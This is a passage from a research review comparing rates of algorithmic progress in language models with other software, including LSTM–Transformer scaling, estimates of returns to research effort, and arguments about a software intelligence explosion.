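This matters for the 2.7-fold yearly rate from Ho and colleagues, whose data begin in 2012 and span the change from LSTMs to Transformers. If most of the improvement came from a steeper scaling curve, their single fitted rate would partly reflect how fast developers increased compute.

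One remedy is to hold compute constant. Using figures from the first version of the reconstruction, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 if compute grew as it did historically, but about every 13 months if compute was fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from replacing LSTMs, so the rate since then would be much lower. The revised figures would change both doubling times, but the calculation illustrates how much of an apparent trend can come from using more compute.

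### How far the curves can be trusted

The reconstruction extrapolates curves from small experiments over about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger than measured, keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain, but the close match with Ho and colleagues' estimate could be a coincidence.

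The published uncertainty in the exponents, at most ±0.001, covers only how well a curve fits the training runs, not mistakes in how the team built or tuned the models. Such mistakes are more likely with the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have done little research on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues checked some of their choices. A two-layer LSTM performed worse than the one-layer version at every scale, and removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings could still reduce the gap or change the exponent.

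Later work also suggests that not every network that reads text in sequence shares the old LSTM's weakness. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared xLSTM, a modernised relative of the LSTM, with an ordinary Transformer. They trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² operations. Throughout that range, xLSTM needed less compute to reach the same loss. Some of the researchers work for NXAI, the company that publishes xLSTM's code, so an independent replication would be useful. The LSTM of 2012 lacked the newer features, so the result does not change how it compares with the Transformer. But measured against xLSTM, switching to a Transformer would count as a loss of efficiency.

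Evidence from released models is harder to reconcile with the argument. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the most capable models improved mainly because their developers used more compute, with only a 7.5-fold gain from algorithms shared across the industry. The largest savings came below the frontier, where the compute needed for a modest capability fell by as much as 8,000-fold. If algorithms helped large training runs most, one might expect the largest savings at the frontier. However, the 8,000-fold figure is a maximum and includes advantages specific to particular developers and models. A modest capability can also have required a great deal of compute when someone first achieved it.

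Some improvements may even save less as compute grows. Patel and Han suspect that selecting text carefully matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless material. Large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. If so, the 12-fold gain they measured from data would be smaller for frontier models, while gains from model design could grow.

The experiments also leave out post-training, which has produced much of the recent improvement in reasoning. Forethought thinks these gains probably depend on scale too, because reinforcement learning works by rewarding successes and so needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute, and a fair test would be difficult because post-training depends on every earlier stage. Epoch AI's review cites evidence against a purely scale-dependent account. Models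 had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

### Whether growing compute shaped the research

The measurements do not explain why researchers found methods that work best at large scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

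where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute and min means the smaller of the two. If A is 10 and T is 100, doubling A doubles capability. Once A reaches 100, further improvements achieve nothing until compute grows. In such a world, better algorithms cannot substitute for more compute indefinitely, which would limit how far automated research could accelerate itself.

But Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation. Developers expected to have more compute each year, so they had reason to look for methods that would benefit from it. If their compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for different methods and found more that worked at that scale. We can't tell from the historical record whether this is right, because compute grew throughout the period.

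### What a larger experiment would test

The final runs of the original experiments took only three days on eight graphics processors. A larger experiment could test whether the gap keeps growing. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM should need about 90 times as much compute to match a modern Transformer trained with 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly 10²⁰ operations. If the gap had stopped growing at the 29-fold already measured, the LSTM would need only about 3 × 10¹⁹. Both amounts are far below the compute Beck and colleagues used in their largest training run.

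A 90-fold gap would make the extrapolation to 2023 much more credible. A gap near 30-fold would mean that the switch to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor in the tens rather than the hundreds, and much of the progress Ho and colleagues estimated would again need another explanation. For a fair test, the experimenters would have to tune the LSTM as carefully as the Transformer at each size. They would also need to repeat the comparison with different training texts and with mixture-of-experts models to learn which other gains grow with compute and which shrink.

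## Research effort and hardware as sources of the gains

In several fields, algorithms and hardware have contributed about equally to progress. New SAT solvers on an old computer roughly matched old solvers on a new one, and Grace credits hardware with about half of the gains in chess and Go. The even split is puzzling because huge companies develop chips in tightly coordinated projects, while algorithms mostly come from small groups of researchers who copy and improve on one another's methods.

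One explanation is that faster computers let researchers test more ideas, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests. Stockfish's developers, for example, test changes by playing thousands of games, so they could try fewer on slower machines. If this explanation is right, algorithms should improve more slowly when hardware does, and hiring more researchers should achieve little without faster machines. The effect should be strongest where researchers learn by experiment and weak where they can analyse algorithms on paper.

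Faster computers may also make existing ideas worth using. Geologists had described three-dimensional surveys before the calculations were practical, and many methods save little computation on the small problems that slower computers can handle. If this effect is large, new software should gain much less on an old computer than on a modern one. Much of the measured progress in algorithms would also stop if hardware stopped improving, however inventive researchers were.

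The similar rates could also be a coincidence, partly due to the choice of examples. If so, the rates should vary widely from problem to problem, with no particular link to hardware.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Nearly half of the textbook algorithm families improved little or not at all, while one in seven improved far faster than hardware, so there is no general rule of equal rates. But newer SAT solvers finished 41 more problems than old ones on the 1999 computer and 111 more on the 2019 computer, as we would expect if some methods need large machines. Stockfish is a counterexample, because its software gain between 2013 and 2021 was about the same whether Hippke slowed the new version or sped up the old one.

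It is harder to test whether faster machines lead researchers to new ideas. Progress on textbook algorithms slowed after the 1970s, when chips were still improving quickly, but researchers work out most of those algorithms on paper. Progress on mixed-integer solvers seems to have slowed after about 2002, roughly when single processors began improving more slowly, though developers may have run out of easy improvements. Parallel algorithms offer a more specific test. The number of processors kept growing after gains in single-processor speed slowed, so if faster hardware leads to new ideas, parallel algorithms should have kept improving while progress on sequential ones slowed. Tontici found that more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones since the 1980s, which fits this prediction, but many sequential algorithms had already reached their theoretical limit.

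These explanations all leave out how many people were doing the research. If research effort grew quickly in both fields, both could have improved quickly even if neither depended much on the other.

### The returns to research effort

Economists often describe technological progress with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho use it in this form:

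(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is efficiency and I is the research effort at a given time, such as the number of researchers. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at once, and it is below 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

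The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. To see what this ratio means, suppose effort grows at a steady rate g_I. Efficiency eventually grows steadily too, at a rate g_A that keeps the right side of the equation constant. This requires β × g_A = λ × g_I, so

g_A = r × g_I

If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative effort.

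Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. More efficient software lets the same computers do more research, so effort becomes I = c × A, where c is constant. Putting this into the first equation gives

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

As efficiency rises, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, and falls if r is below 1. Whenever r is above 1, the equation gives infinite efficiency within a finite time, so it must stop being accurate before then.

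The threshold does not have this importance when people do the research, because even a field with an r of 0.3 can improve at a steady rate as long as the number of researchers grows steadily.

### Stockfish

The best data come from Stockfish. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used 255 measurements of its strength, counting a gain of about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network on which the developers try out proposed changes.

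The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so it is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1. The estimate of λ was 0.39, which means doubling the number of tests makes efficiency grow about 31% faster.

A simpler method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4. This method is valid only when both have settled into steady growth. They had not done so here, and the result was almost three times too high.

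The careful estimate of r also depends on how many rating points count as one doubling of efficiency. Halving that number would double r. Hippke found about 70 points per doubling for Stockfish 8 at moderate speeds, which would raise r from 0.83 to about 1.2, above the threshold instead of below it.

The link between more testing and faster progress is statistically significant, but it doesn't prove that testing causes the progress. People may run more tests when the program is improving quickly, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had no way to correct for this. The number of tests also reflects computing power more than programmers' work, so the estimate is little help in predicting what would happen if there were more programmers but no more tests.

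### Other software and the US economy

For each of four other fields, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had only one average growth rate for efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. They started with a wide range of possible values for r, with a median of 1 and 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and used the growth rate to narrow it.

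| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Median estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

SAT solvers have the highest estimate and the only range entirely above 1, but they also have the weakest data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho did not measure the two-year doubling time but inferred it from Moore's law and the time-leap experiment's conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Grace's summary of the SAT competitions puts the improvement at only 5–15% a year. At that rate, the simple method would give an r of 0.6 to 1.7 with the same author counts, compared with 4.2 for a two-year doubling.

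The result for computer vision is similarly sensitive to the assumed rate of progress. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found by retraining old networks, the simple method would give about 0.8 instead of 1.45.

Counting authors is also a crude measure of effort. It gives someone who wrote one paper the same weight as someone who worked on the problem for a decade, and it leaves out the computers they used. The estimate of r also depends on how broadly the field is defined. A count of specialists in a new subject starts near zero and grows very fast, which makes r look low, while a broader count grows more slowly and makes r look high.

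All of these estimates are well above those for the US economy, where productivity grew by 1.4% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research effort grew by about 5% a year. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.32 from these data, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho got about 0.25 with a different statistical method.

The economic estimates are uncertain because productivity and research effort rose together so closely. Their correlation was 0.974, so 66 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity.

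Computing hardware may have higher returns than any of these fields. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has estimated an r of about 7 for hardware in general and 5 for graphics processors, though these figures may be somewhat too high. If hardware does have a higher r than algorithms, similar rates of improvement would mean that research effort on algorithms had grown faster, which would make the similarity more of a coincidence.

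### The argument for a software intelligence explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, applies this evidence to AI research. A software intelligence explosion is a period when AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone. Eth and Davidson consider what would happen once AI systems could do all the work of AI research.

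They illustrate the argument with a hypothetical AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two such researchers. Whether the next doubling comes faster depends on how many papers it requires.

| Papers needed for each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many as the last | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 0.63 |
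| 1.5 times as many as the last | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months | 1.7 |

Improvements get harder to find in both rows. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the number of researchers, so progress slows. In the second, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Real progress would reach physical limits before then, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

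Even an r below 1 could allow rapid progress for a while. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

Eth and Davidson put the most likely value of r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. They start from the software estimates above and then, based on judgement rather than measurement, allow up to a factor of two for improvements made after training and up to another factor of two for new capabilities.

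They also estimate an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, but tell readers to treat it with particular caution. They divided the 28% median yearly gain for textbook algorithms by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computing degrees. But the 28% applies to problems with a billion items. At a million items, the median is 15% and r falls to about 2. At a thousand items, r is slightly below 1. Most programmers also don't design new algorithms, so the number of programmers may be a poor measure of research effort.

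Eth and Davidson also point out that the usual estimate of progress in language models, about threefold a year, is probably too low. A higher rate with the same growth in research effort would mean a higher r. In Epoch AI's later review, Anson Ho agrees and says his best guess of tenfold a year should raise estimates of r several-fold. Under the simple formula, going from threefold to tenfold a year multiplies r by only about 2.1, because r compares logarithmic growth rates. The increase would be smaller still if research effort has also been growing faster in recent years.

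### Compute as a missing input

Computing power was growing while researchers made the historical gains. Anson Ho argues that estimates of r for AI attribute gains to research effort that came partly from applying a few scale-dependent innovations with ever more training compute. Correcting for this would lower r, perhaps by a lot. Ho considers a software explosion less likely than he did before writing his review. He sees about a 15% chance that software would improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI systems automate the research.

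Experiments also use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

A small change to the equation shows why this matters. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour L and experimental compute E:

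I = √(L × E)

If AI systems supply the labour on fixed hardware, L grows in proportion to A but E stays the same. Effort then grows only with the square root of A, so r must be above 2 rather than 1 for progress to accelerate. If better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs by the same factor, the same hardware can run more experiments. Effort then grows in proportion to A again, and the threshold returns to 1.

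The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the necessary experiments. Eth and Davidson expect they often will. If an efficient method lets a laptop train a model the size of GPT-3, everyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size. They add that AI researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and concentrate on methods that need little training. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

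But some experiments need just as much computation even with better algorithms. A laboratory has to use 10²⁴ operations to observe directly how a method performs at that scale, however efficient the method is. Extrapolating from smaller runs can fail. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers may have found easy improvements each time hardware reached a new scale, and that this source of improvements would disappear if hardware stayed fixed.

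Allowing for fixed hardware lowers the estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. That range includes both accelerating and slowing progress, and the size of the reduction is again a judgement.

The largest models take months to train, which could cause a separate delay. Eth and Davidson think this would postpone an explosion but not prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If efficiency rose 30-fold, for example, they could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

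Historical data are unlikely to settle how much compute matters. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, the world's AI chips about 3.3-fold and the efficiency of training about threefold. When all three grow at nearly the same rate, no regression can reliably separate the effect of staff from that of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams random amounts of staff and compute. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

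### Is AI progress already sustaining itself?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a test of whether AI is already improving AI research enough to make progress accelerate without more staff or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale based on many benchmarks. Their condition is

r × (growth in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

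A model's index score rises by 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. This figure comes from the relationship between training compute and index scores, and deriving it this way assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute at every scale.

They set r at about 1 because efficiency, staff and experimental compute had each grown about threefold a year. At that value, a one-point improvement in capability would have to raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5) for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

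Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is no higher than 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the effect on research as a whole should be smaller still, because labour is only one of its inputs.

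The gap between 9% and 15% depends heavily on r. If efficiency has been improving tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, while effort grew threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%. But technical workers in a survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, and even a twofold gain is about 4% per point, below either threshold. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

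Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. An average over the past two years is also a poor guide to the latest models if the effect of each additional point is growing, as they and their co-authors think it is.

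The calculation holds compute fixed, but AI companies can use higher revenue to buy more chips. That creates another feedback loop, so progress could accelerate even if better software alone would not be enough to cause this. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic effects to be slower. Shortages of electricity or capital could also limit growth in compute.

An acceleration could also end early if AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive steps. If AI makes one almost free but cannot improve the other, the total cost falls by only about half. The burst of progress could end once the steps AI cannot improve make up most of the cost.

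### Algorithms found with the help of AI

AI systems have started to contribute to algorithms outside machine learning, and the 2026 factoring results are some of the clearest examples. The reported savings were about tenfold for Eric Lu's sieving and about 30-fold for each additional key in Google DeepMind's batch method. Lu's estimate combines the gains from the AI agents' work, his own work and the new chips.

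These cases show that AI can help with algorithms in an old and well-studied field, but they are too few to estimate a rate of progress. There is also no record of the effort behind them, including failed attempts, so they cannot be used to estimate r.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has a better record of effort. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% speedup, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed, though METR considers the estimate very uncertain. If the gains compound, the 33-fold speedup took about 350 such steps, or 5,600 hours of work.

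AI agents had made only small contributions to the speedrun by then. METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 to spend on improving a version of the program that people had already improved 77 times. That version is harder to improve than an unoptimised program.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The agent may quickly make the improvements within its reach and leave the harder ones to people. A large speedup on a neglected program is therefore weak evidence that the agent could keep improving a program that experts have already optimised.

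## Is machine learning's rate unusual?

A large speedup on a neglected program is a poor guide to progress on a mature one, and comparisons between whole fields have the same weakness. Ho and colleagues place language modelling among the fastest-improving areas of software, alongside computer vision and reinforcement learning, and say this supports the common intuition that language modelling advances unusually fast. Elsewhere in the paper, they more cautiously call its rate comparable to earlier estimates for other software and "perhaps on the faster end". Epoch AI left out this caution when it summarised the paper for a wider audience, and said the rate exceeds that of other software.

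### The fields side by side

The table converts the main estimates into yearly gains and doubling times, using the same formulas for every field.

| Field | Period | Quantity measured | Total factor | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (SPECInt) | 1978–2017 | Score on test programs | 50,000 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Textbook algorithms, median at a million items | 1940 or later to about 2019 | Worst-case steps | varies | 15% | 5 years |
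| Linear programs, early | 1988–1995 | Solving time | 1,000 | 168% | 8.4 months |
| Linear programs, late | 2001–2020 | Solving time | 9 | 12% | 6.3 years |
| Mixed-integer programs, successive versions | 1996–2017 | Solving time | 680,000 | 90% | 13 months |
| Mixed-integer programs that old and new solvers finish | 2001–2020 | Solving time | 50 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| SAT competition problems | 2007–2011 | Solving time | 1.5 per two years | 24% | 3.2 years |
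| Chess, Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13 | mid-1990s–2021 | Positions examined at equal strength | 800 | 31% | 2.6 years |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 to 13 | 2013–2021 | Computing power at equal strength | 32 | 54% | 1.6 years |
| Factoring a 250-digit number | 1994–2020 | Computation | 10,000–90,000 | 43–55% | 1.6–2 years |
| Simulating magnetic materials | 1970–1995 | Speed gain from algorithms | 10 million | 91% | 13 months |
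| Image recognition, retrained models | 2012–2019 | Training compute | 44 | 68% | 16 months |
| Translation | 2014–2017 | Training compute | 61 | 294% | 6 months |
| Reinforcement learning | up to 2021 | Number of trials | varies | 59–428% | 5–18 months |
| Language models, fitted equation | 2014–2023 | Training compute | 7,400 | 169% | 8.4 months |
| Language models, reconstruction | 2012–2023 | Training compute | 3,360 | 109% | 11 months |

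The early figure for linear programs comes from Ho and colleagues' summary of a 2012 review by Bixby, which reports speedups of more than 1,000 times. Halving the solving time every 13 months for 21 years gives the factor of 680,000. For image recognition, the published doubling time of 16 months comes from a line fitted through all six models. Using only the first and last models would give 15 months.

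The total for language models uses Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate of 8.4 months, which compounds to about 7,400-fold in nine years. They also quote a gain of 22,000-fold for the same years, which they calculated from the pooled results of their ten best equations. Those results give a slightly faster rate.

Ho and colleagues say that better algorithms in other fields often have the same effect as doubling the available compute every one to two years. Of the ten rows on software outside machine learning, four fit that description, one is faster, and the other five have doubling times of 2.6 to 6.3 years. The four that fit also have weaknesses. A solver company's chief executive designed the mixed-integer benchmark, the factoring estimate depends on an untested extrapolation, Stockfish 13 contains a neural network, and the figures for magnetic materials come from a report written to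 win funding. "Every one to two years" therefore describes the faster fields fairly well but is too fast for a typical one.

The summary also slightly misreports the textbook survey. It says 30–43% of algorithm families outpaced hardware on problems of a million items, but Sherry and Thompson found 30% for a million items and 43% for a billion.

By the table's point estimates, language models improve faster than nearly everything outside machine learning. But the 95% confidence interval for their doubling time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, is too wide to distinguish their rate from those of the fastest series for mixed-integer programs or magnetic materials. The interval also does not account for the kind of selection bias Whitfill describes, which could move the estimate in either direction.

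### Grace's survey of six fields

The main earlier comparison across fields was Grace's 2013 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably became twice as good in six months to five years, rapid self-improvement by AI might take about that long.

Grace's six fields were SAT solvers, game programs (chess and Go), factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. One reader of the study's announcement said she had probably chosen them because their data were easiest to get. She described the paper as a collection of first glances.

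Her main finding was that gains from algorithms had been 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, algorithms produce a further doubling every two to four years, an improvement of 19–41% a year.

The individual results vary more widely than the headline range of 50–100%. Mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every year, about twice hardware's pace, while SAT solvers gained only 5–15% a year. Grace could not tell how much of the progress in factoring came from hardware, and she could not convert her accuracy scores for machine learning into speedups. The range is therefore based mainly on chess, Go and simulation. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats it "with low confidence".

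Machine learning looked like a slow field in 2013. Grace reported "steeply diminishing progress" in its accuracy in many areas. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist she quotes at length, described a common pattern in which an almost trivial method sets a fairly high baseline. For example, assuming that a pronoun refers to the most recent possible noun is right 75–80% of the time. Moderate work then brings a clear improvement, but after that even enormous amounts of data and tuning achieve little. In parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence), reported accuracy rose from 90% in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008.

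Grace pointed out that percentages can hide a lot of progress. If the two parsing results came from comparable tests, the rise of about three points would mean a third fewer errors. She also argued that an extra percentage point of accuracy probably improves the usefulness of translation software more at around 90% than at around 30%. More importantly for a comparison with other fields, accuracy scores don't measure how much less computation a new method needs, so a field's accuracy can barely change while the computation needed to reach a given accuracy falls quickly.

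There were already some signs of faster progress. In an email that Grace quotes, the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun wrote that Geoffrey Hinton's team had stunned the field with a 15% error rate in an image-recognition contest where everyone else got 25%. LeCun credited a relatively old method, a very efficient program for graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying out improvements. The winning network, AlexNet, is the baseline for the later 44-fold efficiency gain, so that measurement starts just after this drop in error rate.

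Grace's preference for competitions and problems singled out early is one of her several rules for dealing with biased samples. She also asks what an author wanted to demonstrate. She expects easily measured qualities to improve faster than vague ones, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. For example, voice recognition in one specific setting is easier to measure than the range of settings in which it works well.

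For these reasons, she recommends treating many of her estimates as optimistic rather than representative. An optimistic sample can still be useful because it gives a better picture of the fastest rates of progress.

### Fast fields and young fields

Most of the fast results outside machine learning are doubtful under Grace's rules, because they came from people who sold solvers or wanted support for simulation. The problems in the textbook survey were chosen without regard to how fast they had improved, and their median rate of improvement is 15% a year. Correcting for selection in the other fields therefore makes machine learning look more unusual.

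However, researchers did not choose machine-learning tasks at random either. Image recognition and language modelling are well-known successes with long-running benchmarks, and nobody has sampled machine-learning problems from old textbooks to see how many hardly improved. A fair comparison would match machine learning's best-known successes with those of other fields, or typical tasks with typical tasks. The available data allow only the first comparison, in which machine learning's lead is much smaller.

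Nearly every field in the table has a clear target, so some of the bias towards measurable qualities cancels out when the fields are compared. The bias is probably stronger in machine learning, because a developer can train a model on questions that resemble the test, whereas a factoring program either finds the factors or does not. Allowing for this makes machine learning look somewhat less unusual, at least on rates that depend on benchmark scores.

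A field's age matters more. Linear-programming solvers doubled in speed about every 8.4 months between 1988 and 1995, the same as the central estimate for language models, but later took more than six years to double. Grace reproduces another of Bixby's series, in which algorithms for one type of linear program became 3,300 times as fast by 2004 and then improved little until 2011. SAT solvers also made their largest gains in the 1990s. Comparing language models since 2012 with solvers since 2001 therefore compares a field during its rapid growth with fields whose rapid growth was over. Most of the difference disappears if we compare the rapid periods instead.

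Neither field was new when its rapid period began. The simplex method dates from 1947, and LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits in 1989. Ho and colleagues describe how Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt that network in 2022 and removed 60% of its errors by modernising its training methods without making it larger. That is a modest gain for 33 years, although a fall in errors is not directly comparable to a saving in compute.

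Language models may be unusual in how long their rapid progress has lasted. Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace had changed by letting the rate differ before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. The later rate was always a little faster, but the difference was clear only when they split the data at the start of 2017. Although they had too few models to detect a small change, they found no sign of a slowdown like the one linear programming had gone through by its second decade.

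Mature fields can also speed up again. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* describes a test of the best, middle and worst SAT solvers from each year's competition between 2016 and 2020, all run on the same hardware and the same 400 problems. The best solvers hardly improved until 2018, then a great deal in both 2019 and 2020. Someone measuring progress in 2018 could have concluded that solvers had stopped improving.

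### Approximate answers and larger problems

The textbook survey covers only algorithms that give exact answers, while a neural network needs only to be right often enough, which gives researchers more ways to save computation. Li and colleagues note that approximation algorithms can bring gains many orders of magnitude larger than improvements to exact ones, although most of the textbook problems they studied had no noticeable gain. Allowing approximate answers would therefore greatly raise the rate of improvement in a minority of families but barely change the median. Machine learning would look less unusual compared with the most successful algorithms, but still unusual compared with typical ones.

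Video compression is a closer parallel, since people also judge its results by quality. Sherry and Thompson mention in an early draft that in 2018 Netflix could deliver video of the same quality with a third of the bandwidth it had needed two years before, an improvement of 73% a year. That is close to the rate for image recognition. But the figure measures bandwidth rather than computation, and companies tend to announce their successes, so it shows only that such rates are possible in other software with flexible standards.

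Task difficulty also affects the rate of improvement. Grace grouped the SAT problems that were reused in successive competitions by how long they first took to solve.

| Original solving time | Fall in time per year | Equivalent yearly speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 9% | 10% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 14% | 16% |
| Over 100 seconds | 24% | 32% |

Estimated progress in image recognition is also faster at higher scores. Nobody knows how to match the difficulty of a SAT problem to that of a language test, so part of any gap between the two fields' estimated rates of progress could come from the choice of tasks.

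Problem size makes the largest difference. The textbook medians hold n fixed, while the estimates for language models follow developers as they use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that this regular growth in compute may explain more of the measured progress than a steady flow of discoveries does. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, it estimates a gain of about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023. That is 31% a year, or a doubling every two and a half years, which is about the same as hardware and only slightly above the textbook median for a billion items.

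Letting the problems grow in the other fields also makes the comparison fairer. Between 1997 and 2001, linear-programming solvers became 2.3 times as fast on average but more than 20 times as fast on models with over 500,000 constraints. The larger gain equals 111% a year, almost the same as the 109% that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs for large language models. Both adjustments make machine learning look much less unusual.

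The 20-fold estimate is uncertain because it comes from experiments with small models and leaves out improvements in training text. It is also narrower than what many people want to know. A developer who has more compute every year benefits from methods that work better at large scale, and those methods are real improvements even if they would have been useless in 2012.

### Training costs, money and data

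Studies of solvers usually measure the time needed to solve one problem and leave out the work of developing and tuning the solver. Training compute is closer to that omitted work, because a developer uses it once, before the model answers any questions. Comparing the compute used for each answer in both fields would be more consistent.

This correction makes little difference to the recent rate. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of a given level of language model performance has fallen about threefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports similar gains in the efficiency of running models, but notes that the record so far covers less than a decade. A complete comparison would add each answer's share of the training cost.

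Money and people may explain a larger part of machine learning's lead. A commenter on the announcement of Grace's study pointed to JavaScript engines, the programs in web browsers that run the code on web pages. On one benchmark, using the same hardware, a 2012 version of Chrome was 134 times as fast as the first version of Firefox, from 2002. That is about 65% a year, nearly the rate for image recognition. Four large companies were competing in the field and had invested heavily. The commenter was unsure how objective the benchmark was, and another reader thought much of the gain came from applying well-known techniques to a new technology.

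Machine learning no longer stands out if one compares progress per unit of research effort instead of per year. The estimates of r for computer vision and reinforcement learning lie between those for linear programming and SAT solvers. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the fields, but they give no reason to think that the same growth in effort achieves more in machine learning. Machine learning can still improve unusually fast per year if its research effort grows unusually fast.

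The estimates for language models also count better training text as algorithmic progress, a source of improvement that sorting and factoring lack. In a small experiment by Patel and Han, better training recipes raised efficiency by 24% a year between 2019 and 2025, and better text raised it by 51% a year. Without the gains from text, machine learning looks less unusual, and its 24% a year is no faster than the rate at which SAT solvers improved in Grace's competition data.

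Several of these corrections overlap. Patel and Han worked at small scale, so their 24% already leaves out gains that appear only in large training runs, and subtracting those gains would count the correction twice. No one can yet calculate a single corrected rate, because the adjustments come from different models, dates and tests.

### How unusual is it?

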